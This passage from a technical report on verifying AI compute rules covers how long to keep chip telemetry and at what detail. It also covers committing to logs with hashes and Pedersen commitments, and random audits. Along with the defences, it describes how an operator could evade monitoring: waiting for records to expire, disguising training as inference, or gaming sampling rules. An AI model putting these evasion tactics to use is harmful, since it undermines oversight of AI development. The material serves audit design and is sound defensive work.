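How data protection law treats these records depends mainly on whether they relate to an identifiable person. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the yearly total for a large fleet would not normally be personal data. The one-second log of a chip assigned to one named employee could be, and so could a scheduler log containing usernames. A log with the names removed may still be personal data if someone could reasonably work out the names from other information. The regulation also lets an organisation keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. The possibility that someone might ask for it later would be a weak reason to keep a detailed log of one person's activity for ten years.

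Trade-secret law in the EU and the United States protects information that has commercial value because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An operator can usually show detailed records to an auditor who is bound to confidentiality without losing this protection. If the records leak and become widely known, a court can award damages but can't make the information secret again. Both bodies of law give an operator reason to leave out names it doesn't need and to restrict access to fine detail, though neither sets a bin width.

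### How storage time changes the exposure

An intruder who breaks into an archive can copy everything in it, so keeping detailed histories for a year instead of 30 days exposes about 12 times as much. The difference is smaller if the intruder stays unnoticed and keeps copying new records, because deleting old records doesn't protect those created during the intrusion. After 60 days inside, the intruder would have 90 days of histories under 30-day retention and 425 under one-year retention, less than five times as much.

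Longer histories are also easier to connect with public events. Suppose a cloud provider stores hourly histories for 1,000 customers under code numbers, and one company's rival wants to find its history. The rival knows when the company launched three products and expects its use to have jumped each time. If the customers' jumps are unrelated and 5 per cent of the other customers have a similar jump in any given hour, about 50 of them will match the first launch by chance, two or three will match the first two, and probably none will match all three. A 30-day archive might cover only one launch, but a year's archive could easily cover all three, which may be enough to identify the company despite its code number.

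The secrets that logs reveal lose value with age. Few competitors would pay for the launch date of a model that is already on sale. Whether an operator can safely keep old detail depends on how quickly that value falls compared with the retention period.

Suppose each day's records are worth one unit to a thief when they are new, and that their value halves every h days. If the operator keeps records for R days, the total value of the archive at any moment is

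(h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−R/h))

The table gives the result in units of one day of new records.

| Retention period | Value halves every 7 days | Value halves every 90 days | Value halves every 2 years | Value never falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9.6 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| 90 days | 10 | 65 | 86 | 90 |
| 1 year | 10 | 122 | 308 | 365 |
| 10 years | 10 | 130 | 1,020 | 3,650 |

If the value of a record halves every 90 days, a ten-year archive is worth only 6 per cent more to a thief than a one-year archive. Deleting records once they are a year old therefore does little to reduce the exposure. Cutting the retention period from a year to 30 days reduces it by 78 per cent, because records are deleted while they are still worth stealing. For a secret that goes stale within a week, such as a launch date, even a 30-day period is too long to make much difference.

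An operator can't choose a single half-life for the secrets in a log, because they age at different rates. The end date of a training run may be worthless after the model launches, but the usual gap between training and launch still helps predict the next launch. An architecture may stay in use through several generations of a model. A record of an employee's late-night work remains private after the product is public.

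Old records can also become more revealing as methods of analysis improve. When Xiao and colleagues applied the earlier method of Maia and colleagues to their own cleaned-up signals, it labelled layers with 87.1 per cent accuracy, more than ten percentage points below their new method. Nuriyev and Kulp's two decoders used the same type of expert selections, but one recovered far more text than the other. Someone who steals a log in 2026 can keep it until a better method appears, and the operator cannot delete the stolen copy.

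An old record may become more valuable in a lawsuit. A three-year-old usage history could be worthless to a competitor until a court case depended on whether training had ended by a certain date. The record might help the operator as easily as hurt it, so an operator that deletes early may lose evidence in its own favour.

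## Setting the level of detail and the retention period for each tier

Storing a detailed history costs little, but the risk of exposing it grows the longer an operator keeps it, so operators have good reason to delete it once investigators are unlikely to need it. How long they should keep it depends on how long the run lasted, how long suspicion takes to arise, and how quickly an investigator can get a copy.

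### The minimum period for a detailed history

An investigator who wants the whole run needs the records from its first day to exist until the copying is finished. The retention period R must therefore be at least

R = L + D + C

Here L is the length of the run, D is the delay between the end of the run and the first suspicion, and C is the time needed to request and copy the data.

The example run lasted from 3 March to 1 June. Suppose an auditor compares the operator's totals with its declarations once a month, and the mismatch becomes clear only when the run is complete. In the worst case, the run ends just after one check and the auditor notices the mismatch at the next one, on 1 July. If the request and the copying take 14 days, the investigators have their copy on 15 July, when the records from 3 March are 90 + 30 + 14 = 134 days old.

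Checks may happen less often than monthly. Avellar and Grunewald propose an audit in which cloud providers would report twice a year, and US export rules already require half-yearly reports from data centres with "validated end user" status, a form of advance approval for receiving chips. If suspicion arises 180 days after the run, on 28 November, the investigators have their copy on 12 December, and the minimum retention period is 90 + 180 + 14 = 284 days.

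Copying the data takes up little of the 14 days. One-second telemetry from the run's 10,000 chips totals 2.8 TB over the 90 days, and a one-gigabit-per-second link can transfer that in about six hours. The investigators need the rest of the time to draft the request, agree on confidentiality and work out which chips to ask about.

If the retention period is too short, logs from the start of the run are deleted first. The number of days of logs that remain is R − D − C, up to the full length of the run.

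| Retention period | Days left of the run, suspicion after 30 days | Days left of the run, suspicion after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 | 0 |
| 60 days | 16 | 0 |
| 90 days | 46 | 0 |
| 134 days | 90 | 0 |
| 240 days | 90 | 46 |
| 284 days | 90 | 90 |

An operator that keeps its history for 90 days, the length of the run, therefore loses almost half of it even with monthly checks. Investigators can't tell from the remaining 46 days when the run began, or whether it lasted two months or a year. But at 40 per cent utilisation those 46 days account for 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The run passes that threshold in 29 days, so keeping the history for 29 + 30 + 14 = 73 days would be enough to show that the run crossed it.

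Some questions can be answered from the end of the run alone. A week of one-second telemetry is plenty for identifying the chips and recognising training. Preserving the run's last week requires a retention period of 7 + 30 + 14 = 51 days with monthly checks, or 7 + 180 + 14 = 201 days if suspicion takes six months to arise.

Weight snapshots from the end of a run are even more valuable, because the final weights result from all the training before them. Shavit does not count snapshots taken before a run passes the threshold as evidence of a violation, since the operator could have stopped there. If a rule banned runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, snapshots from the first 29 days of the example run would look the same as those from a permitted run. At Shavit's rate, the 10,000 chips would take about 1,000 snapshots on the last day, and any of them could help prove the violation. Shavit sets no fixed retention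 period for the training transcripts, which the operator keeps until the inspection.

### How monitoring systems thin old data

Server-monitoring software already has tested ways to reduce detail as data ages. RRDtool, an open-source time-series database, stores data in several fixed-size archives, each with its own bin width and number of entries. Once an archive is full, each new entry overwrites the oldest, so the file never grows. RRDtool fills all the archives as readings arrive, so hourly averages, for example, already exist when the one-second readings are overwritten.

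The manual page RRDtool's *rrdcreate* includes an example for power readings taken once a second:

- one-second readings for 10 days (864,000 entries)
- one-minute averages for 90 days (129,600 entries)
- one-hour averages for 18 months (13,392 entries)
- one-day averages for 10 years (3,660 entries)

That makes about a million entries, compared with 315 million for ten years of one-second readings. The first ten days account for 85 per cent of them. With nine signals from each of 100,000 chips and 4 bytes per entry, these archives would take up 3.6 TB instead of about 1,100 TB.

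CloudWatch, the monitoring service run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, combines entries into wider time bins as they age. According to AWS's *GetMetricStatistics*, customers can retrieve data with bins shorter than a minute for three hours, one-minute data for 15 days, five-minute data for 63 days and hourly data for 455 days. AWS confirms that it deletes the data after 455 days.

Thanos, an open-source system for storing measurements from many servers, keeps all data by default. According to its documentation page *Compactor*, it creates five-minute summaries of readings more than 40 hours old, and hourly summaries of five-minute data more than ten days old. The summaries are meant to speed up searches over months or years. Keeping the original readings and both sets of summaries takes about three times as much space as keeping the readings alone, because each summary contains several statistics.

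Users of Thanos have chosen very different retention periods. Red Hat, a software company, originally set its cluster-management product to keep original readings for 30 days, five-minute data for 180 days and hourly data indefinitely. It later changed the default to 365 days for all three. SCS, an open-source cloud project, gives a configuration with periods of two, ten and 15 days. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, sets a default of 270 weeks (more than five years) for both original readings and five-minute data in its *Puppet Class*.

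Bins can also widen gradually instead of in a few large steps. Agrawal and Vulimiri's *Low-Latency Analytics on Colossal Data Streams with SummaryStore* describes a database that continually merges its summaries as they age. It can store about a petabyte of measurements on one server and gives an error estimate with each approximate answer.

How fast the storage grows depends on how fast the bins widen. With bins of constant width, twice as long a record takes twice the space. Suppose instead that the width of each bin is always 1 per cent of the data's age. Day-old data would have 14-minute bins, and ten-year-old data would have bins about five weeks wide. The number of entries between ages a and T is roughly

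100 × ln(T / a)

From one day to ten years, that comes to 820 entries, and a second decade adds only 69.

Faster decay caps the record's size. Agrawal's *Sink or Swim* gives an example policy that halves the number of bits for each value every day, from 32 to 16, then 8, and so on. If one new value arrives each day, the whole record never takes more than 64 bits.

### Where engineering settings fall short

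For the example run, these settings would leave investigators with very different evidence. The run's records are between 44 and 134 days old on 15 July, and between 194 and 284 days old on 12 December.

| Settings | Left on 15 July | Left on 12 December |
|---|---|---|
| RRDtool, power example | One-minute data for the last 46 days, hourly data for the rest | Hourly data |
| AWS CloudWatch | Five-minute data for the last 19 days, hourly data for the rest | Hourly data |
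| Red Hat, former default | Five-minute data | Hourly data |
| SCS | Nothing | Nothing |
| Thanos, default | All readings | All readings |
| Wikimedia | All readings | All readings |

Hourly data can show the run's dates and which chips worked together, but recognising training requires one-second readings, at least in the tests so far. RRDtool's example discards one-second readings after ten days, and CloudWatch discards them after three hours. A 1 per cent rule would give less precise dates, because by 12 December the bins covering the run would be two to three days wide.

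These periods suit the purposes they were designed for. When Amazon extended CloudWatch's retention to 15 months, AWS (2016) said customers could use the data to study seasonal patterns, monthly trends and year-to-year changes. The project page for SummaryStore lists forecasting, anomaly detection and traffic monitoring as uses. Recent data are usually the most useful for such work. For an investigator, however, a record from March may become useful only in November, when a former employee describes what the chips were doing.

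Averages can also hide the events that an investigator is looking for. AWS warns that a CloudWatch graph may look flat over a week but show spikes when viewed over a single day. RRDtool can store each bin's minimum or maximum as well as its average. A ten-minute stoppage is much easier to see in the hour's minimum power than in its average.

The software also depends on honest readings. In RRDtool's power example, a single reading can fill a gap of up to five minutes with identical one-second entries, so an operator could report once every four minutes and still produce a one-second history that looks complete. The same example accepts an hourly average even if half of the readings behind it are missing. This tolerance is useful to engineers who want a continuous graph despite a network fault, but an auditor needs to know how many real readings are behind each entry.

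Setting too short a retention period for the original readings can destroy evidence, because Thanos may delete them before it has summarised them, leaving a gap at every level of detail. Red Hat's *Add validation on Thanos compactor of retention flags* followed an outage in which this happened. A dishonest operator could set the period too short deliberately and call it an accident. The tiers should therefore overlap, so that software can create and check each summary well before the detail expires.

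Systems can also keep data too long, which leaves secrets exposed. Thanos deletes old data only after it finishes summarising, so if summarising keeps failing, it never deletes the old data. It also deletes a whole block at a time, and only once the newest reading in the block has expired. With two-week blocks, some readings last up to two weeks longer than the stated period.

### An illustrative schedule for the example cluster

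The schedule below for the cluster of 100,000 chips is an invented example that no regulator, company or researcher has proposed. It assumes that an auditor checks the totals every month but that suspicion may take six months to arise.

| Record | Bin | Period | Holder | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute total for each chip | One month | 10 years | Chip and auditor | Could these chips have carried out a run above the threshold? |
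| Declared jobs, with the FLOP of each | One job | 10 years | Operator | Does the declared work account for the total? |
| Active time and average power for each chip | One day | 3 years | Operator | When did the chip's work change? |
| Active time and average power for each chip | One hour | 300 days | Operator | Which chips worked together? |
| Nine counters, for one half-minute a day | One second | 300 days | Operator | Was the work training? |
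| Nine counters, continuously | One second | 60 days | Operator | What happened just before a recent run ended? |

The 300-day period is the 284 days from the second case plus a 16-day margin for a slow request. The 60-day period preserves the last 16 days of a run if the auditor notices the run at the next monthly check. Ten years matches the EU AI Act's period for technical documentation. The three-year period for daily bins is a judgement. Daily bins should capture most long jobs, since Yao and colleagues found that jobs longer than a day used 70 per cent of the chip-hours on the cluster they studied.

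The daily half-minute is a sample from the continuous telemetry. The auditor chooses it at random just before the operator deletes the rest, so the operator can't know in advance which half-minute will be kept. It is the same half-minute for every chip, so investigators can see whether the chips' power rises and falls together. Any run of two days or more includes a complete calendar day, and so at least one sample. This covers a run on 100,000 chips that reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, which can take 2.9 days.

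The operator holds the detailed records, and the auditor holds hashes of them. The histories and the job list don't need customers' names, because code numbers are enough to add up each customer's work.

The continuous telemetry takes up 18.7 TB before compression or backup copies, while everything else in the schedule needs less than 50 GB. Almost all the storage savings therefore come from the 60-day limit, and the other limits exist to reduce exposure.

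### Testing the schedule on harder cases

Suppose the run lasts 200 days instead of 90, and suspicion again arises six months after it ends. Preserving records of the whole run would require keeping them for 200 + 180 + 14 = 394 days, so the 300-day tiers would lose the first 94 days of the run. Investigators could still identify the group of chips from the remaining 106 days, then trace those chips back to the start of the run through the daily history. They would lose only the evidence that the chips were training together during the first 94 days.

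An operator might also stretch out a run to use fewer chips at a time and attract less attention. Shavit calculates that, under regular random inspections, stretching out the run improves the operator's chances of escaping detection by less than 5 per cent, because each chip faces more inspections before the run ends.

Investigators can establish less if a suspicion arises much later. If an employee talks two years after the example run, they need records that are 90 + 730 + 14 = 834 days old. By then, only the daily history, the totals and the job list remain. These records let investigators date the run to within a day, estimate its computation and disprove a claim that the chips were idle. But if the operator declared ten unrelated inference jobs, investigators no longer have the hourly stoppages or the one-second samples to contradict that declaration.

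Extending the hourly history to 834 days would help, and the history would take up only 16 GB. But a thief who stole it could learn the dates of several earlier training runs and see more than two years of customer demand. An agreement between rival governments might justify that risk, but a reporting rule for domestic companies probably would not.

Suppose the operator cuts the 300-day tiers to 134 days because its customers demand stricter secrecy. If a record's value to a thief halves every 90 days, the archive's total value to a thief falls by only 29 per cent. For secrets that never lose value, such as a customer's private habits, it falls by 55 per cent. But the operator would then have no detailed evidence about a run that nobody suspects for six months. The shorter period is reasonable only if somebody carries out the monthly checks.

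Wider bins also protect secrets. Replacing the hourly history with the daily one would hide the times of day when customers are busiest, but it would also remove most of the evidence that 10,000 chips worked as a single group. An operator worried about customer privacy might therefore prefer to keep hourly bins only for chips that trained models, though it would then have to prove which chips those were.

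### Keeping everything, or only totals

Both alternatives are simpler than six tiers. An auditor can check one rule more easily than six, and an operator has fewer settings to get wrong.

| | Everything for ten years | The illustrative schedule | Only totals for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion after one month | Full one-second history | Hourly history and daily samples, with continuous telemetry for the last 16 days | Upper limit on the size of a run |
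| Suspicion after six months | Full one-second history | Hourly history and daily samples | Upper limit on the size of a run |
| Suspicion after two years | Full one-second history | Daily history | Upper limit on the size of a run |
| Oldest one-second data a thief could find | 10 years | 300 days, for the samples | None |
| Uncompressed size | About 1,100 TB | About 19 TB | About 0.1 GB |

An AI company that keeps all its logs has to worry about exposure as well as disk space and slow searches. Many engineers would still keep everything, and the Thanos documentation describes keeping data forever as a valid and recommended choice. It advises users to ask whether they will ever need to zoom in on a particular day a year ago, which an investigator could easily need to do. But that advice suits users whose main worries are disk space and slow searches. Keeping everything makes more sense for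 a publicly funded research cluster with few commercial secrets, or for a short period after a new agreement, while the parties find out which records they use.

Keeping only totals suits small operators, because their totals can be low enough to rule out a forbidden run without detailed histories. A regulator could therefore require those histories only from operators whose totals are large enough to include such a run, much as Avellar and Grunewald would limit their audits to heavy users.

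Compute totals alone are not enough for the operator with 100,000 chips, because it could complete a dozen runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in one year. Tiered retention is worth the added complexity mainly for operators of this size.

### Whether a known expiry date rewards waiting

Anyone who knows the retention schedule can work out when a run's detailed records will expire. In the example, the last hourly entries and one-second samples from the run expire on 28 March of the following year. The operator could keep the model secret until then, release it in April, and claim that it came from several smaller runs.

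Ten months is a long wait for a company, because its rivals will probably have released better models by then. A government that wants a model for secret military use loses nothing, since it never has to announce the model. The objection is therefore most serious for treaties, where the parties also have the most reason to cheat.

Intermediate tiers make waiting less effective. The operator that waits ten months still leaves a daily history, which remains for over two more years, and totals, which are kept for ten years. But the operator can still wait until the evidence that distinguishes training from inference is deleted, and that evidence may matter most.

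Checking the records earlier deals with that problem more directly. An auditor who inspects the records every 30 days and needs 14 days to copy them can examine every entry at least once if they are kept for at least 44 days. The schedule keeps all the detailed tiers longer than that. If the auditor tests the one-second samples for signs of training each month and keeps the result, the operator gains much less by waiting for the samples to expire.

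Shavit notes that an auditor can also catch a run before it finishes by setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the real limit and inspecting chips on a rolling basis. With a threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, the example run would become detectable after about ten days, although the auditor would have to inspect roughly three times as many chips. Early detection also shortens the retention period an investigation needs. If the auditor becomes suspicious on day 30 of the run and stops log deletion the next day, a 31-day history covers the run from its beginning.

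But in a monthly check, the auditor can investigate only the questions it thought of at the time. If researchers later discover a new way to disguise training as inference, nobody can re-examine samples that the operator has deleted. The auditor could preserve some samples for re-examination by choosing a few days at random each year and requiring the operator to keep the one-second samples from those days for three years. Since the operator wouldn't know the days in advance, it could not be sure that waiting ten months would remove all the evidence of training.

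Once an inquiry opens, the operator should have to suspend deletion. Courts already expect companies to preserve relevant documents when a lawsuit is likely. If the hold took effect within a day, the 14 days in the formula would become one, and the minimum retention period in the six-month case would fall from 284 days to 271. More importantly, investigators could then spend a year on the inquiry without losing records.

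A hold needs its own limits, because an auditor that could freeze every record indefinitely could keep full detail for ten years despite the schedule. The hold could name the chips and dates it covers and lapse after, say, 90 days unless an independent body renewed it. A hold would also alert the operator that it was under suspicion. Occasional holds on randomly chosen chips would make any one hold a weaker sign of suspicion.

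Existing software makes a hold on deletion awkward but possible. RRDtool automatically overwrites old readings with new ones, so the operator would have to copy the file before the oldest entries disappeared. In Thanos, only one component can delete data, and stopping it prevents all deletion but also stops the summarising. For a long inquiry, copying the relevant blocks elsewhere would be better.

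A hold can't recover records that have already expired, and an operator that controls its own storage may ignore it. The parties should agree beforehand on the consequences if records under a hold go missing. Shavit suggests treating inspections like financial audits, in which refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt. The same rule could apply to an operator that keeps deleting its usage history after the auditor has told it to stop.

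## Summarising and deleting detailed logs so that the totals can still be checked

Deleting a log on schedule can also destroy evidence. If an operator replaces a day of telemetry with one number and erases the rest, an auditor who arrives a year later has only the operator's word that the number is right. The operator can avoid this by fixing and testing the record before deleting anything. There seems to be no published procedure for AI chips, so the one below combines standard cryptography with parts of several proposals:

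1. The chip closes the period. After midnight, it accepts no more readings for the previous day.
2. It computes a summary, such as the day's active minutes and energy use.
3. It computes a commitment to the detailed log.
4. It puts the summary and the commitment in a new entry, together with a hash of the previous day's entry.
5. It signs the entry and sends it to the auditor, who returns a dated receipt.
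6. The auditor picks parts of the log at random, and the operator produces them. The auditor checks that they match the commitment and that the summary follows from them.
7. When the retention period ends, the operator deletes the detail and adds an entry recording the deletion.

The auditor has to receive the commitment before naming its sample. Otherwise, the operator could prepare the sampled hours carefully and invent the rest. The operator also has to keep the log until after the test, or nobody could compare the summary with the readings behind it.

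### Hashes, chains and trees

A hash is the short fingerprint that Shavit's scheme uses for weights. A hash from the common version, SHA-256, is 32 bytes long, and changing a single reading produces a completely different hash.

Suppose a chip in the example run records its active minutes for each hour of 10 March. The run stopped for ten minutes between 02:00 and 03:00, so the value for that hour is 50 and the other 23 values are 60, for a total of 1,430. The simplest commitment is a single hash of all 24 values. If the operator later changes the 50 to a 60, the values no longer match the hash.

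Daily entries can be linked in a hash chain, where each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If the operator later alters the total for 10 March, the hash of that entry no longer matches the one stored in the entry for 11 March. Correcting the 11 March entry changes its hash too, and so on through every later entry to the latest. An auditor therefore needs only the latest hash to detect a change to any earlier entry. The auditor must keep their own copy of that hash, because an operator that controlled both the records and the signing key could rebuild the whole chain.

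Some chips already use a similar method when they start up. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how the hardware hashes each piece of startup software and combines the result with the value already in a protected register, so the final value depends on everything the chip loaded.

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one hour without seeing the other 23 separately. In the version below, each node of the tree also holds a subtotal:

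1. The chip hashes each hourly value.
2. It joins neighbouring hours in pairs. Each new node holds the sum of the two values and a hash that covers both values and both earlier hashes. This gives 12 nodes.
3. It joins those nodes in the same way to get six nodes of four hours each, and then three nodes of eight hours each.
4. It joins the first two eight-hour nodes, and then joins the result to the third. The last node, called the root, holds the total of 1,430.

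To prove that the hour with the stoppage is part of the total, the operator supplies that hour's value and the five nodes that connect it to the root.

| Part of the day | Active minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00–03:00 | 50 | 50 |
| 03:00–04:00 | 60 | 110 |
| 00:00–02:00 | 120 | 230 |
| 04:00–08:00 | 240 | 470 |
| 08:00–16:00 | 480 | 950 |
| 16:00–24:00 | 480 | 1,430 |

The auditor recomputes the hash at each step. If the last hash matches the root in the signed entry, the 50 minutes were part of the 1,430. An operator could lower the total by entering a negative number for another hour, so the auditor should reject any value outside the range from 0 to 60 and sample enough hours that the operator would risk being caught.

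The same method works for the randomly chosen half-minutes in the illustrative schedule. A day contains 2,880 half-minutes, and a tree of that size needs at most 12 hashes (384 bytes) to connect one of them to the root. The operator can delete the other 2,879 and still prove that the one it kept belonged to the original log.

### What a commitment proves after deletion

Suppose the operator deletes the hourly readings on schedule, and a former employee later hands over a copy. The auditor can rebuild the hash tree from the copy and compare its root with the saved one. If the roots match, the copy is the log that the chip originally committed to. A match doesn't prove that the readings were true, because the chip could have committed to false ones. If no copy survives, the auditor can't recover the readings from the root.

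Nobody can reverse a hash, but someone may be able to guess its input. If the summary gives a total of 1,430 and a lowest hour of 50, there are only 24 possible logs, one for each hour in which the stoppage could have happened. A thief could hash all 24 and see which matches. To prevent this, the chip should attach a long random number to each hourly value before hashing it, and the operator should delete the random numbers along with the readings. A surviving copy of the readings is then useful as evidence only if it includes the random numbers.

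After the log is deleted, the auditor can no longer use an ordinary hash to check the addition. The auditor knows that the chip reported 1,430 but has no values to add up, so it must rely on the test it carried out while the log existed.

### Checking a sum without seeing its parts

Electricity suppliers faced a similar problem with smart meters, which may record a household's use every 15 minutes. These readings can show when people wake up, shower and leave for work, but the supplier only needs to know the correct bill. *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* (Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum, 2010) proposed a way to prove that the bill is correct without revealing the readings.

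Their method uses Pedersen commitments. To commit to a reading x, the meter chooses a random number r and calculates

c = gˣ × hʳ

Here g and h are fixed public values, and the multiplication takes place in a mathematical group where nobody can practically work out the exponents from the result. Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents, so the product is a commitment to the sum of their readings.

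A toy example uses g = 2 and h = 3 and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Suppose the readings are 3 and 5, with random numbers 4 and 2:

- The first commitment is 2³ × 3⁴ = 648, which leaves a remainder of 4.
- The second is 2⁵ × 3² = 288, which leaves a remainder of 12.
- Their product is 48, which leaves a remainder of 2.

The readings add up to 8 and the random numbers to 6. Committing to those sums directly gives 2⁸ × 3⁶ = 186,624, which also leaves a remainder of 2. Someone who knows only the two commitments and the two sums can therefore confirm that the readings add up to 8. (Real systems use far larger numbers, since anyone could break this example by trial and error.)

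In the design by Jawurek and colleagues, the meter signs its commitments and sends them with the readings. A small device in the home intercepts the readings, calculates the bill and sends the supplier only the bill, the combined random number and the signed commitments. The supplier raises each commitment to the power of the price for that interval, multiplies the results and checks the product against the bill. The supplier doesn't have to trust the device, because a wrong bill would fail the check.

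To calculate a chip's daily total, the operator would set every "price" to 1. It could then delete the 24 hourly readings and their random numbers, and keep the 24 commitments, the total and the sum of the random numbers. Nine years later, an auditor could still confirm that the committed values add up to 1,430. At 32 bytes each, hourly commitments for all 100,000 chips would take up 28 GB a year. Committing to one signal every second would take 276 GB a day, so the method suits hourly records better than raw telemetry.

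Commitments from many devices can also be combined. *A Comprehensive Review on Privacy-Preserving Metering in Smart Grid for Billing* (2018) describes a network in which meters pass their commitments upwards and the utility multiplies them to check the group's total. An auditor could use the same method to check the total for a building with 5,000 chips without learning any one chip's share. More recent work, such as *Privacy-Preserving Billing for Local Energy Markets* (2024), still relies on this property.

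The parties would have to fix the weights in advance, because an auditor free to choose them could set 23 of them to zero and read the remaining hour directly. The method also works only for sums in which each reading has a fixed weight, so it can't confirm the day's lowest reading or the kind of work the chip was doing.

### What to keep besides the sum

A daily total of 1,430 active minutes could mean one stoppage of ten minutes or 24 stoppages of 25 seconds each. Keeping a few more numbers with the total can preserve such differences.

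| Item | Entry for 10 March | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1,430 active minutes | Comparison with declared work |
| Minimum and maximum | 50 and 60 minutes in an hour | Finding stoppages and sudden changes |
| Distribution | One hour at 50 minutes, 23 hours at 60 | Telling steady work from uneven work |
| Missing time | 0 minutes | Telling an idle chip from an unrecorded one |
| Workload label | Training, with a score of 0.93 | Deciding whether a training rule applied |
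| Context | Chip's serial number, units, software version | Reading the entry correctly years later |

Missing time should have its own field because a cautious auditor must assume that an unrecorded chip was running at its peak rate. If records were missing for 1 per cent of a year's chip-hours on the 100,000-chip cluster, the chips could have performed up to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, about as much as the whole example run. For the operator with 5,000 chips, the same share would be at most 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, too little to change the conclusion that it stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP.

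Each extra field in the summary also gives a thief more information, and the operator will keep the summary much longer than the log. The summary should therefore include only fields needed to answer a question the auditor is entitled to ask.

### Why nobody can recheck an old label

Unlike the other fields, the workload label is a judgement. It depends on the classifier that the operator or auditor had at the time, and classifiers improve.

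Rahman and Tajdari first trained a classifier only on undisguised work. They then developed 20 families of disguises over five rounds and retrained it. For each family, they also tested a classifier trained on other disguises but not on that one.

| Disguise | Training recognised by the first classifier | Recognised after learning from other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Varying how busy the chip is | 6% | 93.9% |
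| Training with the chip mostly idle | 11% | 59.1% |
| Using as little memory as possible | 18% | 98.2% |
| Adjusting the load continuously by feedback | 0% | 80.4% |
| Mixing training with large amounts of inference | 52–60% | 87.3% |

Suppose a developer varies how busy its chips are during training, and the operator uses the first classifier to label 1,000 samples of that training before deleting the original readings. At the measured rates, the classifier would wrongly label about 940 samples as something other than training. The improved classifier would probably have corrected most of these labels, but it needs the deleted readings. Minimums, maximums and distributions can't replace them, because they don't preserve the patterns over time that the classifier needs. An honest operator has the same problem if an old classifier mistook its inference for training.

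A label is more useful if the operator keeps the classifier's score with it. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability of training, and the user sets the threshold. If a chip was labelled "not training" with a score of 0.42, an auditor who later used a lower threshold could treat it as suspicious. The entry should also include a hash of the classifier, so the auditor can find out which version produced the score and what that version tended to miss.

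Storing the classifier's input features instead of the raw signals would save little space. At 4 bytes each, the 166 features for a half-minute window take up 664 bytes, while the nine raw signals take up 1,080. For the few samples that an operator keeps, the raw signals are the better choice because a new classifier may need features that nobody has thought of yet.

### Cankaya's random challenges

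A more ambitious design applies commitments to the content of AI work as well as its amount. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, wants rival states to be able to check which models ran and what people used them for. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Cankaya presents it as a working draft for other specialists to criticise. The design has five main steps:

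1. Monitoring devices called network taps copy the traffic that enters and leaves a group of AI servers, and hash it in batches.
2. An optical splitter sends the same hashes to the operator and the auditor. The operator recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the taps are not leaking anything else.
3. The operator keeps the traffic in readable form, or keeps what it needs to reproduce it. It also writes a list of what each stretch of hashes contains, such as the answer to a particular request.
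4. The auditor later picks hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre.
5. These computers rerun the work and compare their results. At least three separate systems take part, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and only a short agreed answer leaves the room.

The taps don't send timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry stolen information. Each side instead notes when the hashes arrive.

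Random challenges can expose false records with few checks, by the same arithmetic as Shavit's chip inspections. If every check of a false record exposes it, 300 checks give an auditor a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator that falsified 1 per cent of its records, whatever the size of the fleet. Similarly, if the operator in the running example had understated the totals of the 10,000 chips in the training run, a tenth of its fleet, checking 44 randomly chosen daily summaries would give a 99 per cent chance of finding a false one. But if the operator had falsified the readings before the chip hashed them, every summary would pass.

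Under Cankaya's scheme, the operator keeps the readable data "for as long as needed" and the auditor can challenge any hash while the data exist, but the paper gives no period or storage volume. Its reference fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, so half of that fleet would handle 8.5 billion. If each request and its answer took up 10 KB, a figure assumed here for illustration, they would add 85 TB a day. Drives for a year of records would cost roughly $6.2 million at the prices used earlier, or about 0.2 per cent of the price of the chips. A more serious objection than cost is that the archive would contain customers' prompts and answers.

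*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests keeping such data for a short time, perhaps days, especially if checks find no discrepancies. It also suggests keeping only a small sample, which the auditor selects from a list of hashes without seeing the data. An automatic rule, such as keeping every record whose hash begins with three zeros, would be easier to cheat because the operator could make tiny changes to an incriminating record until its hash no longer met the condition.

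### Who bears the burden when data are missing

In Cankaya's design, the operator fails a challenge if it can't produce the data behind the challenged hash or if the data don't match the hash. A rerun that gives a different result leads only to an investigation, because the cause could be either a technical fault or a false claim.

The strict rule for missing data is necessary because an operator could otherwise escape any challenge by deleting the evidence. But it is hard on an honest operator whose drives have failed. Cankaya warns elsewhere in the paper that an agreement would soon collapse if the auditor treated every technical bug as a deliberate violation, and recommends testing for common false alarms and agreeing on how to investigate them. The same approach could apply to lost data. If the parties tolerated the loss of one record in a thousand, the allowance would be too small for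 an operator to hide a run on a tenth of its chips.

"As long as needed" also leaves an operator unsure when it may delete anything. A retention schedule can solve this by setting a date until which missing data count against the operator. After that date, the auditor can't treat missing data as evidence of guilt unless a hold was in force. The deletion entry should therefore give the period covered, the root of the deleted log, the rule that allowed the deletion and the date of deletion.

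### How failures appear in the records

In long-running systems, power fails, clocks drift and parts wear out. A good record helps an auditor tell these faults from tampering, although the two may look the same at first.

| Failure | Sign in the records | Possible innocent cause | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter reset | A cumulative total falls | Power loss or maintenance | A restart count and the last saved total |
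| Clock error | Two entries for one hour, or over 60 active minutes in an hour | A drifting clock | Interval numbers and the auditor's receipts |
| Gap | An interval number with no entry | A crashed logging program | The server's power use during the gap |
| Replaced chip | One serial number stops and another starts | Hardware failure | The old chip and its final reading |
| Premature deletion | A commitment without its data before the expiry date | A failed drive or wrong setting | Backups and the deletion entries |

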